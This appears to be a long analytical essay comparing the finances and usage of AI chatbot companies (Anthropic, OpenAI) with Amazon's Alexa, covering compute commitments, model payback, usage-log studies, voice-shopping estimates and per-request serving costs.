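The ratio appears to include training as well as inference. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Dividing revenue by total spending gives 0.66, close to the 0.69 that Anthropic reports for the end of that year. The ratio is therefore stricter than a gross margin in that it counts the cost of developing future models, but more lenient in that it leaves out staff, sales costs and partners' fees. A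 company needs a ratio above 1 to make a profit, but could still lose money because of these other costs.

The ratio fell to about 1.7 in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion. Between the second and third quarters, each extra dollar of revenue came with about 80 cents of extra computing costs. Some of that computing trained new models, so the 80-cent figure does not measure the cost of serving customers.

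Anthropic blames the operating loss mainly on the donations and on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

Anthropic's second quarter may also have been unusually profitable. The newsletter Analytics Drift points out that SpaceX, which rents computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, charged a reduced rate in May and June while Anthropic was moving onto its machines. A discount averaging $487 million a month over those two months would account for all of the $974 million operating profit. Either side can cancel the contract on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so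 at the full rate of $3.75 billion a quarter, it may well make up most of the $5.0 billion of short-term computing.

### How the two companies count partner sales

Anthropic had 70% more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter, but the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic counts the full price when a customer buys through a partner such as Amazon's cloud, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

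Suppose a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, and the computing costs $40. A company that counts the full price reports $100 of revenue and $60 of costs. One that counts only its share reports $80 of revenue and $40 of costs. Both make a $40 profit, but the margin is 40% for the first and 50% for the second. Counting the full price, as Anthropic does, therefore raises reported revenue and compute efficiency, and lowers the profit margin when there is a profit.

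The difference in method can't explain Anthropic's lead. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, about $8.5 billion in the third quarter, comes through cloud partners. Those partners would have to keep more than 80% of what customers pay to bring Anthropic's revenue down to OpenAI's $10 billion.

### Compute commitments

Anthropic's income depends on future customers, but it has already committed to buying enormous amounts of computing. Published totals for these commitments differ because they cover different contracts and dates. Tully added up seven contracts in the October prospectus, while Mowshowitz gave a rough overall figure. Anthropic left the official total blank in the October filing and filled it in a week later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the official total excludes some expected payments.

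| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases | Tully |
| About $800 billion | Compute commitments as of the October filing | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, in the November amendment | Rijo |
| A further $150–175 billion | Estimated compute payments outside the official total | EconoTimes |

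Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion. At least 49% of the full $895.4 billion is therefore binding, and the share could be much higher, depending on the terms of the other contracts. If 70% of the value of those contracts were also binding, Anthropic would owe about $627 billion in total whether or not it used the capacity.

The commitments run over roughly two decades, so the official total averages about $45 billion a year. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic already spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and earns $68 billion in revenue. The average looks manageable if revenue holds up. However, payments are unlikely to be spread evenly, and Anthropic will need to keep paying for old capacity even if a rival takes its customers.

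Long contracts make sense if a company expects to use what it buys. Suppose a unit of computing costs $1.00 under a long contract and $1.50 at short notice. The long contract is cheaper if the company uses more than two thirds of the capacity (1.00 / 1.50 = 67%). In the profit formula, a long contract lowers the cost of each query (c) but raises fixed cost (F), so profits are higher in good years and losses are deeper in bad ones.

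Anthropic has raised a lot of money to carry this risk. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. On November 19 it raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together these amounts come to about half of the $441 billion.

Anthropic's shares sold at $83 in its IPO and opened at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a closing value that doesn't fit the opening one, since a fall from $111.50 to $97 would reduce $2 trillion only to about $1.74 trillion.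 The two valuations probably use different share counts, perhaps because only one includes shares that employees and noteholders have yet to receive. Either valuation shows that investors expect large profits, but it is not evidence that the profits will come.

### Does a model repay its training?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that an AI company can lose more money every year even though each of its models is profitable. Dubach quotes his example, in which each model costs ten times as much to train as the last and brings in twice its training cost the following year.

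| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The arithmetic is right, but the example leaves out the cost of inference. With that included, the test for a single model is:

**profit over the model's life = m × R × T − D**

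Here m is the gross margin, R is revenue per month, T is the number of months before a newer model replaces the current one, and D is the current model's development cost. In Amodei's example, revenue is twice the development cost, so the model breaks even only if the gross margin is at least 50%. Epoch AI's figures imply that Anthropic's gross margin was 40% in 2025. At that margin, the $200 million of revenue in the example leaves $80 million, which doesn't cover the $100 million of training.

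Sevilla and colleagues applied this kind of test to GPT-5, OpenAI's main model for four months in 2025. Since OpenAI doesn't report revenue by model, they used figures for all of its products over that period. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving $2 billion of gross profit. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. Gross profit therefore covered roughly 40% of the development cost before GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5. At $500 million a month, covering all of it would have taken ten months.

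Staff, marketing and office costs would use up nearly all of the $2 billion. After these costs, the researchers' central estimate is an operating margin of −5% before research costs, with a range of −30% to 10%. OpenAI's audited accounts for the whole year show a loss before research costs of 13% of revenue, which is within that range.

The accounts also provide a check on the main result. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, but the audited figure is $19.18 billion. Raising the cost of GPT-5 in proportion brings it to $6.4 billion. If the gross margin was the audited 43% instead of about a third, gross profit rises to $2.6 billion, which is still only about 40% of the model's cost.

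Deciding what belongs in D is harder. The four-month research period is arbitrary, because some of that work went into later models and GPT-5 also drew on earlier work. Counting only the final training run would make D much smaller. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a minority of research computing at three AI companies, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai. If D included only the final run, GPT-5 might well have paid for itself. But a company can't get a successful final run without the experiments and failures that come before it, so including them is better for judging the business.

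Anthropic's figures for 2026 look much better. In the second quarter, its revenue exceeded all its computing costs, including training the next models, by about $6 billion. That surplus was more than the $4.1 billion Anthropic reportedly spent on training in all of 2025. It also had to cover about $5 billion of other costs, such as staff, some of which would count as the cost of selling existing models. Even so, Amodei's claim fits Anthropic in 2026 far better than it fits OpenAI in 2025, mainly because Anthropic grew so quickly. Its revenue in that one quarter was 2.5 times its revenue for all of 2025, which made the 2025 training bill small by comparison.

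### Zitron's objections and the replies

Zitron doubts that OpenAI can ever become sustainable, mainly because its losses keep growing along with its sales, which should not happen if the losses were a one-time startup cost. He has also questioned whether outsiders understand where the money goes. *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, published on his site before the audited accounts came out, assumed that OpenAI lost $12 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and calculated that its costs that quarter exceeded $15 billion.

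The audited accounts support Zitron on the size of the losses but not on that quarter. OpenAI's costs for all of 2025 were $34 billion. If $15 billion of that fell in one quarter, the other three would have averaged only $6.3 billion. The $12 billion more likely included charges for investors' conversion rights, which made up about half of OpenAI's net loss in the first half of the year.

The most direct reply to Zitron's main argument is *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In its example, a company has a gross margin of 50% and uses half of its computing to serve customers. Revenue from that half pays for all the computing, including research. The company loses money only because it is growing. If it will need three times as much computing next year, half of it to serve customers, and wants to spend as much on research now as it will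 on serving customers next year, research alone needs 1.5 times its current total. On this view, the losses would stop when growth in computing slowed.

This reply holds only if a company could slow its research and keep its customers. If rivals kept improving, many of those customers would leave. Sevilla and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's underlying model within three months, and both OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices in 2026. Some research spending is therefore needed just to keep existing revenue, though nobody outside the companies knows how much. The losses would end if all the leading companies slowed down together, or if one got far enough ahead that customers had no good alternative.

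OpenAI's 2025 accounts also don't meet the post's starting condition. The audited gross margin was 43%, or about 13% counting the cost of computing for free users, and the company lost money even before research spending. Anthropic's 2026 results come much closer to the situation the post describes. Zitron's argument is therefore stronger against OpenAI than against AI companies in general. Sevilla and colleagues think it quite possible that AI companies will become profitable, and point out that Uber accumulated a $32.5 billion deficit before its first profitable year. Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

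### Larger revenue and larger fixed costs than Alexa

Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion in five years, and OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 alone was not far below that. The causes are different. Alexa's users paid almost nothing to use it, whereas people and businesses paid OpenAI $13 billion. But OpenAI's research and development cost more than four times the $4.2 billion of fixed costs that Amazon projected for Alexa in 2021.

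The profit formula puts OpenAI far from covering those costs. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the end of 2025. Dividing OpenAI's gross profit among them gives a contribution of about $6 per user for the year, or a little under $2 if OpenAI counted the computing for free users as marketing. To pay for its $19.18 billion of research, OpenAI would have needed 3.1 billion users at the higher figure and more than 10 billion at the lower, which exceeds the world's population. These contributions are, if anything, too high, because some of the revenue came from businesses that don't use ChatGPT.

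OpenAI therefore can't solve the problem by adding users like the ones it had in 2025, just as Amazon couldn't by selling more speakers. But it can raise revenue per user, which Amazon never managed with Alexa. More users could subscribe, advertising could bring in money from those who don't, and businesses could pay for agents. Anthropic's results suggest that selling to businesses works: by the end of September it had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year. The weakness of that model is its dependence on a few large customers, since Anthropic's five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue.

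### Amazon as a supplier and investor

Amazon lost money on its own assistant but now earns money from other companies' assistants. Its cloud business sells computing to Anthropic under a deal reportedly worth close to $100 billion, and Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Cape Fear Advisors found a gain of $12.3 billion in Amazon's accounts for the first quarter of 2026, mainly from its Anthropic stake. That gain was almost half of what Amazon's devices business lost between 2017 and 2021.

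The gain reflects a higher estimate of what Amazon's stake is worth, and Amazon has not received that money in cash. The same rise in Anthropic's value also produced the large charge in Anthropic's own accounts. Amazon's free cash flow has turned negative as it spends heavily on data centers. Other cloud companies are under similar pressure. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined cash from operations in the third quarter.

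OpenAI has similar ties to its investors. About half of its 2025 costs went to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, and about 9% of its revenue came from Microsoft and another investor, SoftBank. Such arrangements let an AI company grow faster than its sales alone would allow, but they also expose an investor to several losses at once. If Anthropic's revenue fell well short of its plans, Amazon could lose computing sales while its stake lost value, and it would still have to pay for the data centers.

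## Usage records and surveys: what people do with each kind of assistant

Alexa's users brought in too little money to cover its costs, and most ChatGPT users pay OpenAI nothing. How people use these products helps explain why. The best evidence comes from logs, which record every request to a device or service, but surveys can reach people who never share their logs.

### Did people lose interest in Alexa?

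Internal documents behind Anand's 2021 article in Bloomberg Businessweek show that in some years, between 15% and 25% of people who had just started using Alexa had stopped by the second week. Within their first three hours, new users discovered half of the features they would ever use, according to a planning document for 2019 cited by Business Insider.

Amazon replied that the vast majority of customers were still active a month after registering a device, and that the three-hour finding came from 2016 and was no longer accurate. It also told Voicebot that usage was growing and that tens of millions of customers used Alexa every day.

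Amazon's reply doesn't contradict the second-week figures. If 15% to 25% of new users had stopped using Alexa, Amazon could fairly call the remaining 75% to 85% a vast majority. Neither the reply nor the figures show how much those users did with Alexa, since someone who only sets timers can still count as an active user.

The figures in the documents show that some users left at the start and the rest stopped exploring early. Press reports took the documents as evidence of boredom and decline, but the figures could also fit a plateau. A person who ends up with eight regular uses for Alexa would have found four of them on the first evening, and might go on using the same eight for years. Telling a plateau from a decline requires records that cover the same households over a long period.

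### Steady use of a few functions

In a 2019 study summarized by Mozilla, Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan and researchers at Mozilla and Yahoo collected logs from 170 smart speaker users and interviewed another 19. The 82 Alexa users gave 193,665 commands and the 88 Google Home users 65,499. On days when they used the device, Alexa users averaged about 18 commands and Google Home users about 23. The median for Google Home was only 10, so some very heavy use pulled the average up. On both speakers, the three most common uses were music, searches and control of smart-home devices such as lights.

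An earlier study by Frank Bentley and colleagues (2018) used the same Google Home logs, so the two studies are not independent. It found that people rarely explored new topics, even though the logs covered an average of 110 days. *Investigating the Day-to-Day Experiences of Users with Traumatic Brain Injury* (2023), which reviews this research, notes that music was the most popular command in Bentley's analysis. Searches came first on Google Home in Ammari's analysis. The researchers presumably sorted the same commands into different categories, so small differences between such studies mean little. The review also covers a 2018 study by Sciuto and colleagues, which found that people preferred smart speakers to phone assistants, and that use depended on where in the home they put the speakers and how many they had.

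The longest record comes from Trippas, Gallagher and Mackenzie (2024), in *Re-evaluating the Command-and-Control Paradigm in Conversational Search Interactions*. In late 2023, they paid 173 Google Assistant users to share logs that went back as far as 2021. The logs held 627,978 entries, including 392,919 spoken commands and questions. The most active users had more than 500 entries a month throughout the period, while the least active often went months without using the assistant.

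The mix of commands had barely changed since Bentley's study, apart from a rise in smart-home control:

| Share of commands | Google Home, 2016–17 | Google Assistant, 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Music and other audio | 40% | 40.2% |
| Smart-home devices | About 10% | 26.5% |
| Weather | 6% | 5.4% |
| Alarms and timers | 6% | 5.6% |

The smart-home figure for 2016–17 comes from Ammari's study, which may have used a narrower category. People probably also owned more smart lights and plugs by 2021, and a voice assistant is a convenient way to switch them on.

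Use was also brief. Trippas and colleagues grouped entries into sessions, starting a new one after 15 minutes of inactivity, and 55% of the 292,098 sessions contained a single entry. The assistant answered from a web page in fewer than 2% of sessions. The researchers defined longer searches for information as sessions with at least five such answers and found only 70, more than half of them from five people.

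These logs fit a plateau much better than a collapse, but they can't rule out a decline. Trippas and colleagues recruited people who still considered themselves Google Assistant users, which left out people who had stopped using it. In a study by Beneteau and colleagues, cited in the 2023 review, families did use and explore their Echo Dot less over time.

Total use could still grow, as Amazon insisted, because more people were buying speakers. Long and Chilton (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers*, cite surveys in which the share of American adults using a smart speaker rose from 8% in 2017 to 35% in 2022. That growth did not help Amazon's finances much, because Amazon had little to sell to people who used their speakers for music, lights and timers. According to Fortune (2022), sources told the Wall Street Journal that "many customers use Alexa for only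 a few functions."

In the survey that Trippas and colleagues ran alongside the logs, 85% of respondents were at least slightly satisfied with Google Assistant. Long and Chilton argue that people undervalue the simple uses, which demand almost no attention and help when their hands are busy. Alexa could therefore be a good product for its owners and still lose money for Amazon.

### Why few other functions caught on

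Alexa had more than 45,000 skills by 2018, but a speaker has no menu to list them, so users had to know or guess what to ask for. The families Beneteau studied often learned of new functions from friends and relatives rather than the Alexa app. Long and Chilton interviewed 15 smart speaker users and identified four main reasons they didn't use the devices more: it was hard to find out what the devices could do, input and output were slow, the devices couldn't handle complex tasks, and users wrongly expected a device with a human name and voice to have human abilities.

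Listening is slower than reading, which matters most when there are several options. A person can glance at ten products on a screen, but a smart speaker has to read them out one at a time. Lynch (2018), in *Do you use Amazon Alexa to buy stuff?*, points out that Alexa shoppers could not easily compare prices or scan reviews. They might also worry that Alexa had ordered the wrong item or chosen one that Amazon wanted to promote.

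Errors made longer tasks harder still. In Ammari's logs, 11% of Alexa entries and 17% of Google Home entries were commands the device failed to understand or other conversation it mistook for a command. If a device misunderstood 11% of commands, and each error were independent, a one-step request would succeed 89% of the time, but a five-step task would finish without an error only 56% of the time (0.89⁵). At an error rate of 17%, the five-step figure would be 39%. The true error rates are probably lower, since some of the logged errors were background conversation, but errors would still add up over a long task. An error in the middle of booking a trip may also mean starting again, which is worse than having to repeat "set a timer".

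Even simple commands could require exact wording. One of Ammari's interviewees complained that "turn the light off" did not work in the kitchen, and that the command had to be "turn the kitchen light off". The Reuters Institute's *The Future of Voice and the Implications for News*, based on research in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, also found that use was mostly basic and that complex tasks caused much frustration.

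Outside developers had little reason to fix these problems. In *The Reality Behind Voice Shopping Hype* (Anand, 2018), an earlier article for The Information, a developer who had built more than a dozen Alexa skills for clients said he knew of none that paid for its own development. Companies commissioned skills mainly for publicity. An app store improves when popular apps make money and attract more developers, but this never happened with Alexa's skills.

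Chatbots built on language models avoid some of these obstacles, because their users don't need to know the name of a skill and most of them use a screen. It's unclear whether these advantages will help the rebuilt Alexa+ when people still use it through a speaker.

### How many people shopped by voice?

Shopping was the use that mattered most to Amazon's plans, and estimates of how many people used voice assistants to shop range from 2% to more than 70%. The lowest comes from Anand's 2018 article, in which two people briefed on Amazon's internal figures said that about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought something by voice so far that year. One of them said that about 90% of those buyers did not try it again.

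Surveys gave far higher figures. MarTech's *Amazon internal data suggest ‘voice-commerce’ virtually nonexistent* (2018) compares the 2% figure with several of them, and Anand cites another by Voicebot, a publication that covers the voice industry.

| Figure | Who was counted | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | People with Alexa devices (internal data) | Bought something by voice in 2018 so far |
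| 20% | People with Alexa devices (internal data) | Used any shopping command, such as tracking an order |
| 16% | American smart speaker owners (Voicebot, 2018) | Shopped by voice at least monthly |
| 26% | American smart speaker owners (Voicebot, 2018) | Ever bought something by voice |
| 19% | All consumers (Walker Sands, 2017) | Bought through any virtual assistant in the past 12 months |
| 57% | Smart speaker owners (NPR and Edison Research, 2017) | Ever ordered something with the device |
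| More than 70% | Smart speaker owners (NPR and Edison Research, 2018) | Bought at least one item in the past three months |

Much of the gap comes from the different periods the figures cover. The 2% covers only part of one year, while the 57% covers everything an owner had ever ordered. Someone who tried voice shopping once in 2016 would count toward the 57% but not the 2%.

The 19% figure is for a different group of people. Only 8% of Americans used a smart speaker in 2017, so if Walker Sands surveyed typical American consumers, most of those who said yes must have used an assistant on a phone. Voicebot's *The Information Says Alexa Struggles with Voice Commerce* (2018) also reports that more than half of voice shopping took place on phones.

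Survey results also depend on wording, because "shopping" can mean browsing, adding detergent to a list or paying for it. In Amazon's own data, the figure for any shopping command is ten times the figure for actual purchases. Anand describes Voicebot's 26% as people who had made a purchase, while Voicebot describes it as people who had used the device for shopping. A respondent who had asked Alexa where a parcel was might report using the device for shopping but not making a purchase.

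Voicebot suggests two other reasons for the gap. People outside the United States may have shopped by voice less often, which would lower Amazon's overall figure but not the figures from American surveys. The sources might also have seen data for only one product category.

These differences can't explain the highest figures. Voice shopping would have had to spread extremely quickly for more than 70% of owners to have bought something in the last three months, when only 57% had ever done so a year earlier. Yet Voicebot reports that Edison's 2018 research found only 17% of owners had ordered a new product and 17% had reordered one, so at most 34% had done either. The 70% figure probably came from a broader question or from a subset of owners.

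Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018) reports that Amazon disputed the internal figures but gave no others. Amazon told Anand that "millions of customers use Alexa to shop", which could be true if it counted the 20% who used any shopping command. MarTech doubts that people would lie in anonymous surveys, and they probably didn't, but they could have misremembered or counted an order they placed on a phone after asking Alexa about it. Amazon's systems record purchases, so the internal figure is the better guide to completed sales if the two sources relayed it correctly.

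Some reports also miscalculated the number of buyers. Tom's Guide's *Alexa Voice Shopping Is Way Less Popular Than We Thought* (2018) turned 2% of about 50 million devices into 100,000 buyers. The correct result is one million, as International Business Times (2018) calculated. If 90% of those buyers did not buy again, roughly 100,000 did. Even one million is probably too high, because it treats every device as a separate owner. A Voicebot survey found an average of 1.8 smart speakers per owner, which would reduce the number of buyers to about 560,000.

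The choice between these figures matters less than it seems for Amazon's profits. The investment bank RBC Capital Markets estimated in 2017 that voice shopping through Alexa could bring in $5 billion to $6 billion a year by 2020. At the 7% margin Amazon earned on its North American sales in 2025, $6 billion would produce $420 million of profit. The devices business lost more than $5 billion in 2018, so voice shopping would have covered less than a tenth of that loss even if this optimistic forecast had come true. People who bought by voice mostly ordered household staples such as paper towels and detergent, many of which they would presumably have bought from Amazon anyway.

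Quartz cites a 2017 survey in which American Alexa owners spent $1,700 a year at Amazon, compared with $1,300 for Prime members. If the Echo had caused the whole $400 difference, it would have earned Amazon about $28 a year per owner at a 7% margin. But keen Amazon shoppers were more likely to buy an Echo, so the Echo may not have caused all of the extra spending. Downstream impact has the same weakness.

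### What people do with ChatGPT

OpenAI has published far more about its users than Amazon has about Alexa's. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher read them. The sample covers the free, Plus and Pro plans but excludes business accounts, users who gave their age as under 18 and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

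By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or just under four each a day. Trippas and colleagues' volunteers gave their voice assistants about 2,270 commands each, or a little over two a day if the logs covered nearly three years. Ammari's volunteers gave many more than four on the days they used their speakers. These figures may be too high for a typical user, because people who volunteer their logs are probably keener than average and several members of a household may share a speaker. Even so, the difference between Alexa and ChatGPT does not seem to be that people made few requests of Alexa.

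People did use the two products for very different things. Chatterji and colleagues put nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations into three broad categories:

- Practical guidance, such as tutoring, how-to advice and a workout plan fitted to one person.
- Seeking information, such as facts about a product or a recipe, which the researchers call a very close substitute for web search.
- Writing, which includes emails, translations and summaries. About two thirds of these requests ask ChatGPT to change text that the user supplied.

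Three categories also made up most Google Assistant commands (63%): smart-home control, playing media and audio controls. But the commands within these categories vary little, since thousands of them are requests to turn a light on or off, whereas a single ChatGPT category covers both help with algebra and a plan for marathon training.

The broad categories may still hide a good deal of trivial use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, points out that the most influential reports come from the companies that run the chatbots, and that outsiders can't examine what the categories contain. Rewording a text message and editing a job application can both count as writing, though most people would pay much more for the second.

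### Personal use is growing fastest

Work accounts for a shrinking share of messages on consumer accounts, although the number of work messages is still rising:

| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
| Not work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8 times |
| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

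Chatterji and colleagues found that the shift came mostly from changes within each group of people who had joined at the same time, rather than from new users with different habits. For example, someone who started using ChatGPT for work might later have begun asking it about cooking or health too.

The trend continued after the study ended. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work share fell steadily through December 2025, and OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* found that the balance between work and personal use in the first quarter of 2026 was in line with past trends. OpenAI also noted more recurring tasks, which suggests that people were forming habits.

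Growth in personal use is a mixed result for OpenAI. Employers may pay for a tool that saves staff time, but someone who wants a recipe can find one free through a search engine. Axios suggests that personal use could help OpenAI's advertising business. Without ads, each extra personal message from a free user only adds to OpenAI's costs, as each extra timer set on Alexa did for Amazon.

People do value this use, though. Collis and Brynjolfsson, cited by Chatterji and colleagues, used choice experiments to estimate that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion to Americans in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. OpenAI's worldwide revenue that year was $3.7 billion. The estimate also covers other companies' products, and what people choose in an experiment may differ from what they would pay every month. But it suggests that chatbot companies collect only a small part of the value they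 create, and that they have more room to raise revenue than Amazon had from people setting kitchen timers.

### Coding and business use

Programming seems to make up a much larger share of Claude's use than of ChatGPT's. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming. They compare this with 33% of work-related Claude conversations, a figure from a 2025 study by Handa and colleagues for Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude.

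The first percentage is a share of all messages, while the second is a share of only the conversations that might involve work. Even if every ChatGPT message about programming were for work, programming would make up about 16% of ChatGPT's work messages (4.2 / 27), still less than half of Claude's share. On this fairer comparison, the difference is closer to two to one than to the eight to one that the raw figures suggest.

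Both companies' figures also give an incomplete picture of who pays. OpenAI warns that its public data exclude business accounts and Codex, its coding agent, and so probably understate business and technical use. Counting messages further understates agents' share of use. At the 1,200-fold difference in tokens that Bai and colleagues measured, coding agents would use more than half of all tokens even if they handled only one conversation in a thousand and the rest were ordinary chats.

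People at work also ask for different things. Chatterji and colleagues classified 49% of all consumer messages as asking for information or advice, 40% as asking ChatGPT to produce something and 11% as expressing a view or feeling. Among work messages, 56% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and nearly three quarters of those requests were for writing. Collab365's *OpenAI data shows ChatGPT shifts from questions to work* reports that in later data, people at work were more than twice as likely to ask for a task or finished output as people outside work. Such output is easier to charge for than an answer to a casual question, because an employer can compare it with what an employee would cost.

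Anthropic's accounts also indicate that paid use of Claude is concentrated in business, since much of the company's revenue comes from large customers and through cloud companies, which sell mainly to businesses. Coding is a large part of that use. ChatGPT's revenue has a broader base.

### Who stays and who pays

The evidence that chatbot users stay is encouraging but incomplete. OpenAI found that use of ChatGPT deepens over time, whereas Alexa users discovered half of the features they would eventually use within three hours. But *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, a press article on the 2025 study, reported that message rates among established users had been flat for three months from June 2025. This may have been seasonal, since those months included the summer holidays in many countries and nearly half of the messages from adults came from people under 26, many of them presumably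 students.

Deepening use also differs from retention, because average use can rise when light users leave. Suppose ten people join, and five send two messages a day while the other five send six. The average is four. If the five light users leave, the average rises to six, although nobody is sending more messages. Amazon's second-week figure measures departures directly, but OpenAI's figures on deepening use do not, so they can't show whether ChatGPT keeps more of its new users than Alexa did.

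ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 700 million in July 2025 to 1.2 billion by December 2026, so it has at least gained users faster than it has lost them. But Alexa's installed base also kept growing while Amazon lost money on it, so the number of ChatGPT users who pay is a better guide to whether ChatGPT will lose money too.

About one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users subscribes, or roughly 100 million people. If each paid $20 a month, the price of Plus, they would bring in $24 billion a year, nearly half of OpenAI's revenue run rate of roughly $50 billion. This estimate is rough because some pay $200 a month and others pay less than $20. Still, it suggests that ordinary subscribers provide a large share of OpenAI's revenue, even though most of their messages probably have nothing to do with coding.

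Only one in twelve pays, but those who do pay every month. Most of the 2% who shopped by voice with Amazon did so only once, and the company kept only a few cents of each dollar they spent. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year for the assistant itself. At a 7% margin, a voice shopper would have had to buy about $3,400 of extra goods a year for Amazon to keep the same amount, before the cost of running either assistant.

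Raising the share of users who pay will be difficult if growth comes mainly from people with less money. Chatterji and colleagues found that use was growing faster in low- and middle-income countries than elsewhere, and $20 a month is a much larger part of a typical income there. Still, if one more weekly user in a hundred subscribed at that price, OpenAI would gain 12 million subscribers and about $2.9 billion a year in revenue. It would need another 80 million subscribers to bring in the $19.2 billion it spent on research and development in 2025, before counting the cost of the computing they use.

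## Measurements of cost: a voice command, a chatbot answer and an agent's task

No company publishes what it spends on a single request, which is c in the profit formula. But cloud companies and model developers publish their prices, which can be used to roughly estimate the cost of an Alexa command, a chatbot answer and an agent's task.

### An Alexa command cost well under a cent

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out a service called Lex that other companies use to build bots that understand speech. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, writes that Lex uses the same speech recognition and language understanding as Alexa and costs about $0.004 per spoken request. According to AWS's *Amazon Lex*, each spoken input counts as one request. Reading the reply aloud costs extra. AWS's *Amazon Polly Pricing* lists $4 per million characters for a standard voice, so a 100-character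 reply costs $0.0004, bringing the whole command to about $0.0044.

That price presumably includes a profit for Amazon, so Alexa's own cost was probably lower. Buying the parts separately gives a lower estimate. Dasha's *Speech-to-text pricing for production voice AI* found speech recognition priced from $0.15 an hour, or about $0.0002 for a five-second command. Lex charges $0.00075 to interpret a text request. Adding the standard voice brings the total to about $0.0014 a command.

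The yearly bill depends on how many people used Alexa and how often. Amazon said in 2021 that tens of millions of customers used it every day, so 100 million daily users is a generous assumption. The Google Assistant users who shared their logs with Trippas and colleagues averaged a little over two commands a day, while the Alexa users in Ammari's study averaged 18 commands on the days they used their speakers.

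| Yearly cost for 100 million users | At $0.0014 per command | At $0.0044 per command |
|---|---|---|
| 2 commands a day | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 18 commands a day | $0.9 billion | $2.9 billion |

Even the highest figure, which assumes full retail price and a rate of use that few people keep up every day, is below the $4.2 billion of fixed costs that Amazon projected for 2021. Staff and other fixed costs therefore probably explain much more of Alexa's losses than serving commands does. Discounts on speakers were also small compared with fixed costs.

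The estimate uses current prices, but computing cost more in Alexa's early years. It may also understate the cost of Alexa's voice. Amazon has written that the computing needed to make Alexa speak more naturally was expensive, and AWS charges four times as much for its more natural "neural" voices as for standard ones. A neural voice would nearly double the lower estimate, to about $0.0026. However, Amazon could record a common reply once and replay it at no extra cost.

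### What sets the cost of a language model's answer

A language model runs on specialized chips that are expensive to rent, so the cost of an answer depends on how much chip time it takes. *Minions* (2025), a paper on splitting work between a user's device and the cloud, describes how a model produces an answer. The model reads the whole question in a single pass, then needs a further pass for every token it writes. In each pass, the chip loads the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory. Unless many requests share the chip, this loading takes longer than the calculation.

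Sharing a chip among users is therefore the main way to make answers cheap. Once the chip has loaded the parameters, it can use them to produce the next token for many users at once. According to *Minions*, calculation becomes the bottleneck for most models only when more than 100 requests share the chip. Below that number, one more request adds very little cost.

A hypothetical example shows how much the cost per token falls when users share a chip. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and generates 100 tokens per second for a single user. It produces 360,000 tokens an hour, at $5.56 per million. If 50 users share the chip and each gets 80 tokens per second, it produces 14.4 million tokens an hour, at $0.14 per million. But a provider needs enough chips for its busiest hour and pays for them even when demand is low, such as at night. If the chip sits idle half the time, the cost doubles to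 $0.28 per million.

*Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) found that the cost of an output token varies 10- to 48-fold with the number of requests sharing the hardware. A provider with few customers can therefore pay many times more per answer than a large one running the same model.

*Token-as-a-Utility* also found that the same content takes 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens in Malay as in English, and up to 7.65 times as many in Tamil. ChatGPT is growing fastest in low- and middle-income countries, so answers to some of its newest users may cost more than answers to Americans.

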